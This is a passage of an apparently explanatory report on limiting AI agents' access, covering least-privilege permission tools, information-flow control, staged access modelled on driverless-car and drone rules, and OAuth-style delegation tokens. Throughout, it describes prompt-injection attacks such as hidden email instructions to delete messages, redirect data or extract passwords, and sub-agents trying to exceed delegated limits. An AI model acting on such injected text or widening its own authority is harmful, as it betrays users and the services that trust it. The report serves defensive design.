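6x<sub>1</sub> + 9x<sub>2</sub> + 4x<sub>3</sub> + 30x<sub>4</sub>

while making sure that at least one granted permission covers each operation:

- find: x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>4</sub> ≥ 1
- read: x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>4</sub> ≥ 1
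- send: x<sub>3</sub> + x<sub>4</sub> ≥ 1

This is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Full access alone would satisfy all three conditions, with a weight of 30. Without it, the agent needs "read mail" and "send mail", which also cover finding the message and have a combined weight of 13, so the solution is x<sub>2</sub> = x<sub>3</sub> = 1. Choosing the permission with the lowest weight for each operation separately would have added "search mail", for a total of 19. Overlaps like this are common. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 operations have more than one permission route.

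Suppose the message contains a hidden instruction to delete it afterwards, and the agent adds this to its plan. Only full access covers deletion, so the user sees a request for full access when the task is just to send a reply, and can refuse. But if the user had granted full access the week before, MiniScope would set x<sub>4</sub> to 1 from the start, and the deletion would go ahead without a request.

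Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real applications and compared it with language models that chose the permissions themselves. For tasks that spanned several applications, the permissions GPT-5 chose allowed 12% more operations on average than MiniScope's, and those chosen by Qwen 3, a smaller open model, allowed more than twice as many. The researchers also applied the calculation to commercial products and found that ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested permissions covering 50 operations, when 32 would have been enough for the tools it offered.

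MiniScope made tasks take 1–6% longer. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many attacks it stops. MiniScope guarantees only that every call that goes through falls within a permission the user granted, so an attacker can still misuse any operation within that permission.

The smallest set also depends on what the software counts. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, generated tasks from the tables in which Microsoft and Google list the operations that each permission allows. About 30–33% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, which connects programs to Microsoft's online services, had no single smallest grant, compared with 3.2% of the Google tasks. Because Xu didn't take the tasks from real work, these figures don't show how often agents meet the problem there.

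Xu gives the example of reading information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One permission that would be enough for this allows 286 operations, including some that change data. Another allows only reading, but covers 565 operations across many more services. MiniScope's measure would favour the first. A company that worries more about damage than disclosure would probably prefer the second, so Xu proposes showing such alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

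Letting a newer model choose what access to grant doesn't fully solve the problem. Six frontier models nearly always chose a minimal grant when offered a mix of minimal and larger ones. But in 22.1% of 1,708 decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk.

### Permissions over resources in programs and web pages

MiniScope's permissions are only as precise as the groups that a service publishes, so permission to read a calendar may cover every date in it. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the resources themselves, which it arranges in a hierarchy like folders on a disk. In a calendar, years contain months, which contain days. A permission combines an action with one part of the hierarchy, such as reading June 2026, and covers everything below that part.

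When an agent calls a program, AC4A intercepts the call, uses a function supplied by the application to work out which resources the call needs, and subtracts those the user has granted. If the agent asks for the user's free time in June and July but may read only June, AC4A blocks the call and shows the user that access to July is missing.

For web pages, a configuration file links buttons and other elements to the same resources. Before the agent sees a page, AC4A hides the elements it may not use. An agent with permission to read June can see that month in Outlook's web calendar, but not the button for saving a new event. A single permission therefore applies whether the agent calls the calendar directly or opens it in a browser. Progent would need a separate rule for each tool that reaches the calendar.

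Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a tic-tac-toe game and on a flight booking that involved Outlook, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. They deliberately triggered forbidden requests, such as ones to read July's calendar or the user's card details, and AC4A blocked them until the user added permission. These demonstrations show that the mechanism can work on real websites, but they don't measure how often it stops attacks or prevents legitimate tasks from being completed.

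According to the AC4A paper, the main practical limitation is the effort of writing and maintaining the configuration files. The one for Outlook's calendar was written without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it. Mistakes are also more dangerous than in Progent, because AC4A lets the agent see any page element that nobody has listed.

Even a correct permission can allow too much. An agent given permission to change a day's calendar events so that it can move one meeting could later delete another. If an event this week is labelled "weekly", the agent also learns something about next week's calendar, which it has no permission to read.

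### Tracking where data came from and where it may go

The mechanisms described so far mostly control whether an agent may access something. Information-flow control tracks the data after the agent has accessed it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual labels, which mark data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have influenced it, and as public or secret.

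When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive of their trust labels and the more restrictive of their secrecy labels. For example, if a coding agent summarizes a confidential customer log (trusted and secret) together with a bug report from a stranger (untrusted and public), the summary is untrusted and secret. If the rules say that only public data may leave the company and only trusted data may influence a deployment, the summary can do neither.

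Once an agent has read a stranger's bug report, anything it does next may depend on that report, so a strict system would label the rest of its work as untrusted. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this by keeping untrusted data away from the model that plans. If a user asks an agent to send some minutes to the client whose address is in Bob's latest email, that model plans the steps without reading the email.

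1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program to get the email, extract the address and send the minutes there.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records that the address came from Bob's email.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks whether the minutes may go to an address from that source.

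Hostile text in the email may supply the wrong address, but it can't add a step such as forwarding the inbox, because the program is already written. The check in the last step may catch the wrong address if someone has written a suitable rule.

FIDES, a more flexible approach, tracks labels throughout the agent's work and hides selected data from the planning model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, reports that agents using it could securely perform a wide range of tasks on AgentDojo, with "a modest loss in utility" compared with unprotected agents. Shi and colleagues write that CaMeL also makes agents less useful and requires developers to redesign them, while FIDES requires someone to label data sources in advance.

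The loss of usefulness is clearest in the to-do-list task, where a planner that never reads the email can't carry out the list because the email contains the plan. Zhou and Zhang suggest that a user could decide in advance to accept instructions from a particular source, such as a manager's task list, within a fixed set of actions. That restores some usefulness, but an attacker who gained control of the list could then direct the agent within those limits.

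Letting only a little untrusted information through isn't always safe either. A system might accept only a "yes" or "no" from a document on whether a draft may leave the company. Zhou and Zhang point out that this one word could release confidential data, so the system has to check whether the source has the authority to decide.

These guarantees depend on correct labels. If someone marks a shared folder as trusted but strangers can write to it, the software will enforce the wrong rule. Some programming languages also make it hard to follow every path that data might take. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that CaMeL's planning language, a restricted form of Python, still has features that prevent strong guarantees.

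### When the check works but the limit is wrong

A user's limit can also be lost before it reaches the software that should enforce it. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then gives the agent a general credential for sending mail. Each component works as designed, but the mail service would accept that credential for any message to any recipient.

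If P is the set of effects that the user approved and E is the set that the running system allows, the requirement is

E ⊆ P.

In this example, P contains one message to one person, while E contains every possible message. Checking the condition requires an accurate description of what each tool does. If a tool starts forwarding its data to an outside company but keeps the same name and inputs, a rule about names and inputs would not detect the change. MiniScope's guarantee therefore covers only services that behave as specified.

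Software can enforce a limit only on the tool calls it checks. Progent, which does this checking, can run as a separate program between an agent and its tools, so users can add it without changing the agent. But tools built into the agent may bypass that program, and a developer has to build Progent into the agent to cover them.

### The trade-off between restriction and usefulness

A system that refused every request would stop every attack, so the number of attacks stopped means little unless we also know how much useful work was lost. The published tests of AgentBound, MiniScope and AC4A don't show how many more tasks agents fail under them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege. It recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented.

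More precise limits can reduce the trade-off. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that ordinary permissions cover a kind of operation, such as making payments, even when the task needs only one particular payment. Its system, PAuth, works out the exact operations a request implies. In tests based on AgentDojo, it allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. This is the best combined result among these systems, but the benchmark's tasks have clear goals. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that requests in ordinary language can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request may lead the system to allow more than the user intended.

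Precise limits also take work to write. Even a simple rule, such as allowing purchases under $200, currently requires AC4A to treat those purchases as a separate kind of resource. Precise limits don't help when the software can't distinguish a wanted action from an unwanted one, as with two payments of the same size to two unfamiliar suppliers.

Fixed limits suit diagnosis better than deployment, because a coding agent can't deploy code without access that could do damage. A limit can confine the agent to one service and let it deploy only tested code, but it can't establish that the new version is a good idea.

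Somebody complains the same day when a limit blocks useful work, but nobody may notice that a limit allows too much until there is an accident or an attack. An organisation that adjusts its limits mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen them.

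## The case for widening access in stages, as with driverless cars and drones

An organisation could instead give an agent narrow access at first, record how well the agent works, and widen its access one step at a time as the evidence justifies it. Regulators of road vehicles and aircraft have developed this approach in the most detail.

Tests in a laboratory or simulator leave out much of what an agent will meet in real work, so nobody can know how it will perform until it has done some. But real work requires access, and full access is dangerous while people know so little about the agent. Widening access in stages lets the agent make its early mistakes where they do little harm.

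A rough calculation shows how evidence and access can grow together. Let r be the highest failure rate that the evidence so far can't rule out, n the number of tasks the agent does each month, and L the loss from one failure. The expected monthly loss is then at most

r × n × L.

Suppose a company will accept an expected loss of $1,000 a month. If its agent might fail as often as once in 100 tasks, and each failure costs $1,000, the company can give it 100 tasks a month. Once the company can rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000, it can give the agent 1,000 such tasks a month, or 100 tasks on which a failure would cost $10,000.

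This works only if r stays the same when the work changes, and it may not. An agent that rarely fails at small repairs may fail often at large ones. A careful scheme therefore ties each grant of access to the conditions in which the agent earned it, and requires new evidence when those conditions change.

Staged access also makes better use of people's attention than having them approve every action. They make a few large decisions, with data and time to think, and software can enforce fixed limits between those decisions.

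### California's three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to deploy its vehicles commercially. Each stage has its own permit.

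| Stage | Who drives | What a company needs first: light vehicles | What a company needs first: heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | The system, while a trained person in the driver's seat watches and can take over at once | Tests in controlled conditions that simulate the intended roads | The same |
| Driverless testing | The system, with remote staff available to help | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver | 500,000 test miles with a safety driver |
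| Deployment | The system | A further 50,000 miles without a driver | A further 500,000 miles without a driver |

Heavy vehicles are goods vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds or more. For these, a company can count up to 400,000 miles driven in other states toward each stage, if it supplies the reports that California would have required. During testing, companies can carry members of the public but can't charge them. Robotaxi companies also have to satisfy a second state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission.

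Reaching the minimum mileage doesn't entitle a company to a permit. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company applying to deploy driverless vehicles must also report the past year's collisions, hard braking and occasions when a vehicle got stuck in traffic. The DMV must then be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The law firm Covington points out that the rules don't define this phrase, which leaves the DMV a lot of discretion.

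Regulators also have to decide which events count as evidence. California used to collect reports of every disengagement, meaning any time the driving system was switched off during a test. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports gave little insight into safety because they mixed real failures with routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies now report takeovers made in response to a malfunction serious enough to stop the system driving reliably. This is probably a better measure, and it no longer penalises companies for having cautious test drivers. But the company has to judge why the driver took over, and it benefits from classing a takeover as precautionary.

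### The safety case

Miles show only what has already happened. The rules therefore also require a *safety case*, which California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the company's engineering has kept the risk reasonable. It has to address five areas:

- functional safety, such as what happens when a sensor or brake fails
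- safety of the intended function, which concerns a system that works as designed but still misjudges a situation
- AI safety, meaning risks peculiar to machine learning
- cybersecurity
- operational safety, or how the company runs and maintains its fleet.

To argue that its car is safe near schools, a company might claim that the car will stop for a child who runs out between parked vehicles. That claim depends on smaller ones: that the sensors can detect a child at a certain distance, that the software slows the car where parked vehicles block the view, and that the brakes can stop it from that speed. The company needs evidence for each from track tests, simulations or road data. A reviewer can then check whether the argument leaves anything out, such as what happens when low sun blinds a camera, even if the car has never hit anyone.

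The safety case grows as the company moves through the stages. The DMV lists 14 elements, and four of them apply only once the car operates without a driver: the operational design domain, remote operations, dealings with police and fire crews, and misuse by passengers.

The state asks companies to describe the case and how the evidence supports it, since the full evidence can be very long and technical. Reviewers therefore depend partly on the company's own account, although the DMV can ask for more information and consult outside experts. The DMV also acknowledges that no single overarching standard exists for these systems. The state's approach is still stricter than federal practice. According to Covington, the national road-safety regulator has encouraged voluntary safety assessments for nearly a decade, and companies have mostly sent it high-level descriptions that it neither approves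 nor comments on.

### Adding freeways, a new city or bad weather

A deployment permit covers one operational design domain. The company certifies that its vehicles can't drive themselves outside that domain. It also lists conditions the vehicles can't handle reliably, such as certain weather, and explains how a vehicle will stop safely if it encounters them.

Seven kinds of change require a new application: a different level of automation, a new type of road, an increase of more than 15 miles an hour in top speed, a new area, the removal of a listed restriction, a new vehicle model, and different days or hours.

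| Expansion | Why it needs a new application | What the company would have to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Freeways | New type of road, and perhaps a much higher top speed | That the car can merge, and can reach a safe stop from high speed |
| A new city | New area | That the car can handle local road layouts, signs and driving habits |
| Heavy rain | Removal of a listed restriction | That the sensors and brakes still work well enough, and that the car can detect when the rain is too heavy |

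The last column gives examples of arguments, which the rules don't specify. In each case, the California DMV requires an updated safety case, which can draw on simulation as well as road tests, and at least 25,000 more test miles (250,000 for heavy vehicles). The company can't deploy the change until the DMV approves it. To test the expansion without a driver, the company first has to complete the extra miles with one.

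The extra miles must cover the intended domain, but the rules for light vehicles set no minimum for miles in the new conditions. If 2% of the miles were driven in heavy rain, 25,000 miles would include only 500 in those conditions. A company could meet the overall minimum with very little evidence about the conditions it wanted to add, so the DMV has to judge whether the safety case makes up for that.

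Some limits stay in place however good the record is. Driverless heavy trucks may not use local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, except on a direct route between places such as depots and warehouses. The DMV kept this restriction because residential neighbourhoods, school zones and city centres are complex.

The DMV can also narrow the access it has granted by reducing a company's fleet, area or hours, or by requiring it to put safety drivers back. Local emergency officials can order vehicles out of an area. These partial restrictions make it less risky to grant access early, because the state can respond to a problem without closing the whole service.

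### Part 108 and drones that fly out of sight

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, has proposed another way to grade drones' access to airspace. Its current rules for small commercial drones, Part 107, require somebody to keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. The proposed Part 108 would set standard conditions for flying drones out of sight, for uses such as deliveries, farming, surveying and public safety.

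The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two proposed kinds of authorisation for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Lower-risk operations would need a permit, which the FAA could issue promptly, and higher-risk ones would need a certificate. Pillsbury (2025), a law firm's summary of the proposal, gives the main limits.

| | Permit | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | Up to 100 drones for deliveries, or 25 for farming, surveying or civic uses | Larger fleets |
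| People below | Population density categories 1 to 3 | Categories 4 and 5 as well |
| FAA review | Lighter and quicker | Thorough review beforehand and closer oversight afterwards |
| Extra duties | Fewer | A safety management system and a training programme |

The categories run from 1, for the most sparsely populated areas, to 5, for the most densely populated, and the restrictions and safety measures increase with each one. No drone would be allowed to fly over a large open-air gathering such as a concert. Under either authorisation, the operator would need the FAA's approval for the area it wanted to use. It would have to state the area's boundaries, the approximate number of daily flights, and the take-off and landing sites, and it would also have to plan for lost communications.

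In the earlier calculation, fleet caps limit n, the amount of flying, while the density categories and weight limits reduce L, the harm from a crash. An operator can increase its fleet size, the weight of its drones or the population density of the area they fly over if it reduces one of the others. For example, a heavy drone over a field may endanger fewer people than a light one over a street. The proposal sets weight limits of 55, 110 and 1,320 pounds, depending on the use. According to Pillsbury, drones for surveying and civic uses could weigh up to 110 pounds, including their cargo.

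Manufacturers would set each aircraft's limits, including speed, range and the weather it can fly in, and operators would have to stay within them. These limits resemble a driverless car's operational design domain. The manufacturer would test the aircraft against standards agreed by the industry, and the FAA would accept the results instead of requiring a traditional airworthiness certificate.

In California, a company has to complete each stage before it can begin the next. Under Part 108, the FAA would instead grade operations mainly by how much harm they could do, and its summary of the rule includes no requirement to hold a permit before seeking a certificate. A large, well-prepared operator might therefore start with a certificate, provided it passed the more thorough review.

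The FAA widened access in stages for the drone industry as a whole, rather than company by company. Its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) calls this a "crawl-walk-run approach", in which small early operations supplied data for later rules. The 2016 rules required most commercial drones to stay in sight. The FAA then ran pilot programmes and gave some companies waivers for routine longer flights before proposing Part 108. A new company can therefore benefit from evidence that others gathered, which California's mileage rules mostly don't allow.

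The proposal isn't yet law. The FAA published it in August 2025, nearly 11 months after Congress's deadline, and sent a final version for White House review on 10 July 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the FAA missed the 7 December deadline for the final rule, and that the review was still unfinished the next morning. The final rule may change the limits above, which come from the proposal.

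### What is wrong with waivers

A waiver is an exception for one operator, based on that operator's plans. It suits a new technology because the regulator can examine an unusual flight without first writing a rule for every flight. It also limits any mistake to one operation.

Waivers work badly once many companies want to do similar things. Each company has to make its own case, and the regulator's experts have to go over questions they have already answered for others. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, calls the present system a "patchwork" that made innovative uses possible but limited their scale. Published tiers let a company see in advance what it needs for the next step, so it can plan and invest.

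*Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how drones helped emergency crews find survivors and passable roads after Hurricane Helene struck North Carolina in 2024. But the requirement that operators keep their drones in sight hampered the flights that could have helped most, such as surveys of long stretches of flooded highway and deliveries to isolated communities. Delaying access can therefore also cause harm, which a regulator may notice less readily than a crash.

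Part 108 would help mainly by removing the need to settle the basic standards each time. The FAA would still approve each flying area and consider proposals to fly several drones at once case by case.

### The objections from both sides

Companies object that stages slow down useful services. Covington warns that manufacturers may have to allow for delays when they plan technical or operational changes, because changes to a permit bring new mileage and paperwork. How long the driving takes depends on the size of the fleet. Fifty test cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover 25,000 miles in five days, but a start-up with two cars would need about four months. For a large company, preparing the safety case and waiting for a decision probably take longer than the driving. The DMV has 30 working days to say whether an application is complete, and another 30 to point out deficiencies.

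Others think the stages give access too easily. Unions and some politicians oppose driverless heavy trucks on any terms. California's governor vetoed a bill against such trucks in 2023, and the state's Teamsters union has threatened to sue over the new rules (Mishra, 2026, for Reuters). More test miles would not necessarily satisfy people who object to losing jobs or to having no driver at all.

The technical worry is that test miles may miss rare events. If a dangerous failure happens on average once in 1/r miles, the chance that n miles of testing contain none is approximately

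e<sup>−rn</sup>.

If a failure happens on average once in a million miles, there is about a 95% chance of seeing none in 50,000 miles. That chance is still about 90% over the 100,000 miles that a light vehicle needs before driverless deployment, and 37% over the million miles that a heavy truck needs. After deployment, a fleet that drove ten million miles a year would have about ten such failures a year.

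Testing over the minimum mileage therefore catches common faults but is likely to miss rare ones. The stages are still useful, because a company that skipped them would encounter the common faults in public as well. The company has to address most of the rare events in its safety case, through simulation and reasoning about what could go wrong. A later section covers how far a good record can justify wider access.

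Grading can also be based on the wrong risk. CSIS criticises the proposed Part 108 for using population density to help decide which drones must be able to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position. The proposal would require this only in busy airspace around larger airports and over Category 5 areas. Population density is a reasonable guide to the harm from a falling drone, but a much weaker guide to the chance of hitting a plane. A drone might be more likely to meet a low-flying aircraft, such as a crop sprayer, over empty farmland than over a town.

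A single scale hides the fact that an operation can rank at the bottom for one danger and near the top for another, which is a serious flaw for staged access. CSIS would base the requirement for detecting aircraft on the chance of meeting them. That would be more accurate, but it would make the tiers harder to understand and administer.

### Grading software agents in the same way

CSIS suggests that Part 108 could become a model for other autonomous systems. The closest existing proposal for software is Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificate. Like a driving permit, the certificate applies only under stated conditions. The proposal doesn't specify how much experience an agent needs before moving to a higher level of autonomy.

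An employer could add that part itself. For the coding agent from the earlier examples, the stages might look like this, with invented figures.

| Stage | Access | Evidence needed to move up |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Edits a private copy; a developer checks every push | 500 pushes, with a reason recorded for each refusal |
| Unsupervised, low stakes | Pushes to one internal tool that no customer uses | 2,000 further changes, plus tests with hostile instructions hidden in the files |
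| Limited release | Deploys to 1% of customers, in working hours only | Three months of results and a written safety case |
| Wider release | Deploys one service to all its customers | A new application for any other service |

Several features of the permits also suit AI agents. The share of customers exposed to a change corresponds to population density, and a cap on the number of copies running at once to a fleet limit. The employer can move the agent back a stage without switching it off, and can state beforehand which evidence would justify more access, so that a busy team doesn't grant it just because the agent has been convenient.

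Software agents are easier to test repeatedly than driverless cars. An employer can run the same task a thousand times in a sandbox, or have a new version redo all of last month's work overnight. Road tests can't repeat the same traffic exactly, although simulators can come closer.

The boundaries are harder to transfer to AI agents. A car's software can check whether it is on a freeway, but no clear boundary separates routine code changes from other changes. A two-line change to a settings file may be harmless or expose every customer's data. The employer therefore has to define the domain in terms that software can check, such as particular projects, commands and credentials, and the definition will be imperfect.

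Past performance is also a weaker guide when an agent may be attacked. An attacker can study the agent and wait until it has earned permission to deploy, whereas rain doesn't get heavier because a car has learned to drive in drizzle. Cars face some deliberate attacks too, which is why their safety cases cover cybersecurity, but most of the hazards they meet on the road aren't attempts to misuse their permissions.

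The assumption that a permitted system stays the same is the hardest part of this approach to apply to AI agents. An agent can change overnight if its provider updates the model or a colleague connects a new tool. California's rules for driverless cars offer limited help with this. A company has to give the software version of each test vehicle, but a software update isn't among the seven changes that require a new deployment application. Unless the update also changes something on that list, the company largely decides whether the new version is as safe as the old one, and the DMV learns of problems through later reports.

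That may be tolerable for a car, whose manufacturer controls the software and has to validate safety updates before release. Many employers don't build the model their agent uses or decide when it changes. They would need a different list of triggers, including a new model, tool, credential or source of data. Feng and colleagues propose renewing an agent's certificate when it gains a consequential tool.

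If every such change sent the agent back to the first stage, however, an agent with a new model each month might never reach the last stage. One compromise would be to follow California, which requires a company adding a new city to complete half the miles needed for an original application. An employer could similarly keep the old version working while the new one repeats some earlier tasks and works briefly under supervision. But if the provider withdraws the old version, the employer has to either interrupt the work or let the new model use access that the old one earned.

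## The case for delegating through credentials that are narrow, traceable and expire

Agents send requests to banks, shops and databases that the agents' owners don't control, and each of these services has to decide whether to grant them. Some researchers and companies therefore propose giving every agent its own identity and a digital credential that records who sent the agent, what it may do and when its permission ends.

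As with the coding agent's shared repository, the service should make the check, but it can enforce only the limits it knows about. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that current ways of limiting agents are one-sided. If a user tells an agent to spend no more than $500, for example, the shop never learns of the limit and will accept an order for $600.

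In one example, a doctor's agent signs in to a patient portal with an ordinary login. The agent can process only text, but the portal treats it as a doctor and gives it every record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it didn't use all the information. If the portal had been given information about the agent's limits, it could have prompted a person to review the video.

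Such credentials would also give businesses less reason to shut agents out, since a shop that can't tell a customer's agent from a fraudster's bot may block both. Proof of permission also matters legally. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a deal can bind someone who never authorised it if a reasonable outsider would have believed that person's representative had permission. South and colleagues say it is uncertain how this doctrine will adapt to AI agents, but a business that can check a credential has less need to judge an agent's authority by appearances.

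### How OAuth lets a user delegate without sharing a password

Much of the technology for this already exists. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a person give one service limited access to their account at another. For example, a traveller can let a calendar app read their bookings from an airline. The traveller signs in with the airline, without giving the app their password, and agrees to the request. The airline's system then gives the app a *token*, a digital credential that services accept as proof of specific permissions.

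*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how agents could use OAuth. Suppose Maria, a purchasing manager, wants an agent to vet possible suppliers through a service that sells company records. She would let it read 100 records and spend $500 within an hour.

1. The agent's software asks the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens for the records service, for access. The server opens a page in Maria's browser.
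2. Maria signs in there, ideally with a passkey or another method that resists phishing. The page shows which agent is asking and what it wants, and she approves. (A later section covers who is entitled to give such consent.)
3. The server sends the agent a code through the browser. The agent returns the code with proof of its own identity and receives a token in exchange. Someone who intercepted the code couldn't use it without the agent's own credentials.
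4. The agent sends the token with each request for a record.
5. The service checks the token and the request, then supplies the record or refuses.

| Information in the token | In this example | What the service can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| User | Maria | Records that Maria herself may not buy |
| Agent | Her supplier-checking agent | Requests from agents that the service doesn't accept |
| Intended service | The company-records service | Tokens meant for a different service |
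| Scope | Read 100 records and spend $500 | The 101st record, or a change to Maria's account |
| Expiry | 11:00, an hour after she approved | Any request after 11:00 |

OAuth scopes are often just short labels such as "read records". The token would need extra fields to specify the limits of 100 records and $500, and the service would need software to enforce them.

If Maria gave the agent her password instead, it could do anything she can, including changing her payment details, and the service's logs would record its actions as hers. The agent would keep its access until she changed the password. An attacker who used prompt injection to get the password from the agent could sign in as Maria from anywhere.

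Kasselman and colleagues would prevent that kind of theft by keeping all credentials away from the language model. The software around the model would hold them and attach them to requests. They also advise against static API keys (in effect, long-lived passwords for programs) because anyone who copies a key can use it and the key doesn't identify the agent.

Under their proposal, a click in the agent's own window would not count as authorisation, which makes sense because a compromised agent might fake one. The software would have to turn the click into a grant from the authorisation server, for example by having the server send a request to an app on Maria's phone.

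OAuth works best when the user already has an account with the service. South and colleagues also want agents to be able to prove their authority to strangers, including other agents. If a hospital's agent sends claims to an insurer's agent, for instance, the insurer needs to know that the sender isn't an impostor. They propose three linked tokens:

- a user token of the kind that people already use for everyday logins
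- an agent token, which identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations
- a delegation token, which the user signs and which refers to the other two, with a scope and an expiry time.

Any service that trusts the company that issued the user's identity can check all three. This is a proposed design, so it doesn't show how well it would work across thousands of services.

### Why a sub-agent can't pass on more than it received

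Agents often hand parts of a job to other agents. Under attenuation, an agent passes on only part of its authority, so the delegate never holds more than the delegator. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), argues that attenuation keeps a compromise of one minor agent from spreading through a whole network.

Suppose Maria's agent asks a sub-agent to check the Portuguese suppliers. At 10:20 it gives the sub-agent permission to read 20 records and spend $50 over the next ten minutes. The sub-agent then brings in a helper and tries to give the helper broader permissions than its own.

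| Limit | Maria's agent | Sub-agent | What the sub-agent offers the helper | What the helper can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 100 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Spending | $500 | $50 | $200 | $50 |
| Expiry | 11:00 | 10:30 | 11:20 | 10:30 |

If the grants in a chain set record limits of r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub>, …, r<sub>n</sub>, the last agent can read at most

min(r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub>, …, r<sub>n</sub>)

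records. A new grant can lower this minimum but can't raise it. The same rule applies to money and expiry times.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest building such tokens on existing formats, including Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues published in 2014. A Macaroon protects its limits with a keyed hash, a function that turns a key and a piece of text into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the key.

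1. The records service has a secret key, k. It computes s<sub>0</sub> = H(k, token number).
2. It writes down Maria's limits, c<sub>1</sub>, and computes s<sub>1</sub> = H(s<sub>0</sub>, c<sub>1</sub>). Maria's agent receives the token number, c<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>1</sub>.
3. The agent adds the narrower limits, c<sub>2</sub>, and computes s<sub>2</sub> = H(s<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>2</sub>). The sub-agent receives the token number, both sets of limits and s<sub>2</sub>.

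To remove c<sub>2</sub>, the sub-agent would need s<sub>1</sub>, which it can't work out from s<sub>2</sub>. If it changes "20 records" to "40 records", the code will no longer match when the service recomputes the chain from k. Adding another line that allows 40 records has no effect, because the service enforces every line. Maria's agent can narrow a token like this without contacting Maria or the authorisation server, so attenuation needn't slow the work down.

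The mathematics doesn't stop Maria's agent from carelessly handing over its own token with the full limits. Tying a token to its holder's cryptographic key helps, because a sub-agent with only a copy of the token couldn't use it. An agent that is competent to buy records may also be a poor judge of which other agents to trust. Tomašev and colleagues propose "meta-permissions", which would limit what an agent may pass on.

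Attenuation also fails to limit the total. Maria's agent could give $50 each to eleven sub-agents, and they could spend $550 between them while each stayed within its own limit. If x<sub>0</sub> is what Maria's agent spends and x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>m</sub> are what its sub-agents spend, the service has to enforce

x<sub>0</sub> + x<sub>1</sub> + … + x<sub>m</sub> ≤ 500.

This requires a record of all past spending that derives from Maria's original grant, just as the earlier example required a record of what the two purchasing agents had each bought. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a system that keeps such a history and a budget for each session. Its guarantee assumes that the software decides on requests one at a time. Otherwise, two sub-agents could both see the last $50 and spend it.

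Limiting spending across several unconnected services is harder still. The services would need a shared record of spending, or Maria could split the money in advance, with $300 for one service and $200 for another. Splitting is safe, but the agent may run out of money at one service while some is left unused at the other.

### Tracing an action back to a person

After a mistake, Maria's firm would want to know which agent made it and on whose authority. Kasselman and colleagues would require a log that reveals any tampering and identifies the agent, the user, the resource, the requested action, the decision and the time. With a shared password, the firm would have to guess whether Maria or one of several agents had bought the wrong records.

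Long chains complicate this, because Maria's agent may not deal directly with the helper. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent check its own delegate's work and send a signed report back up the chain, so Maria's agent would rely on the sub-agent's report about the helper. A signature proves who wrote the report, not that it is correct, so they also suggest that a trusted third party certify the sub-agent's checking process.

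They also propose "liability firebreaks" for long chains of delegation. At certain points, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human user for fresh authority. Software can't pay damages, so in practice a company would have to cover any liability an agent accepted.

### Payment mandates and computing budgets

Companies have worked out signed delegation in the most detail for payments. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that existing payment systems are designed for a person clicking "buy" on a trusted website. AP2 instead uses *mandates*, which are signed digital statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay.

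In one of its examples, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they become available. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. One tells the merchant which tickets and sellers are acceptable. The other is for the companies that handle the payment, and it limits the amount, the recipients and the card. The user reviews both on a separate screen, which must run ordinary code rather than a language model, and confirms them, for example with a fingerprint. The screen's software then signs the mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use a stolen copy, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.

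When the tickets go on sale, the merchant signs the exact order. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that order and amount, and sends them with the open ones. The merchant checks that the order meets the user's conditions, and the company that supplies the card details checks the payment. A hash of the order links the two mandates, so the agent can't use approval for concert tickets to pay for something else.

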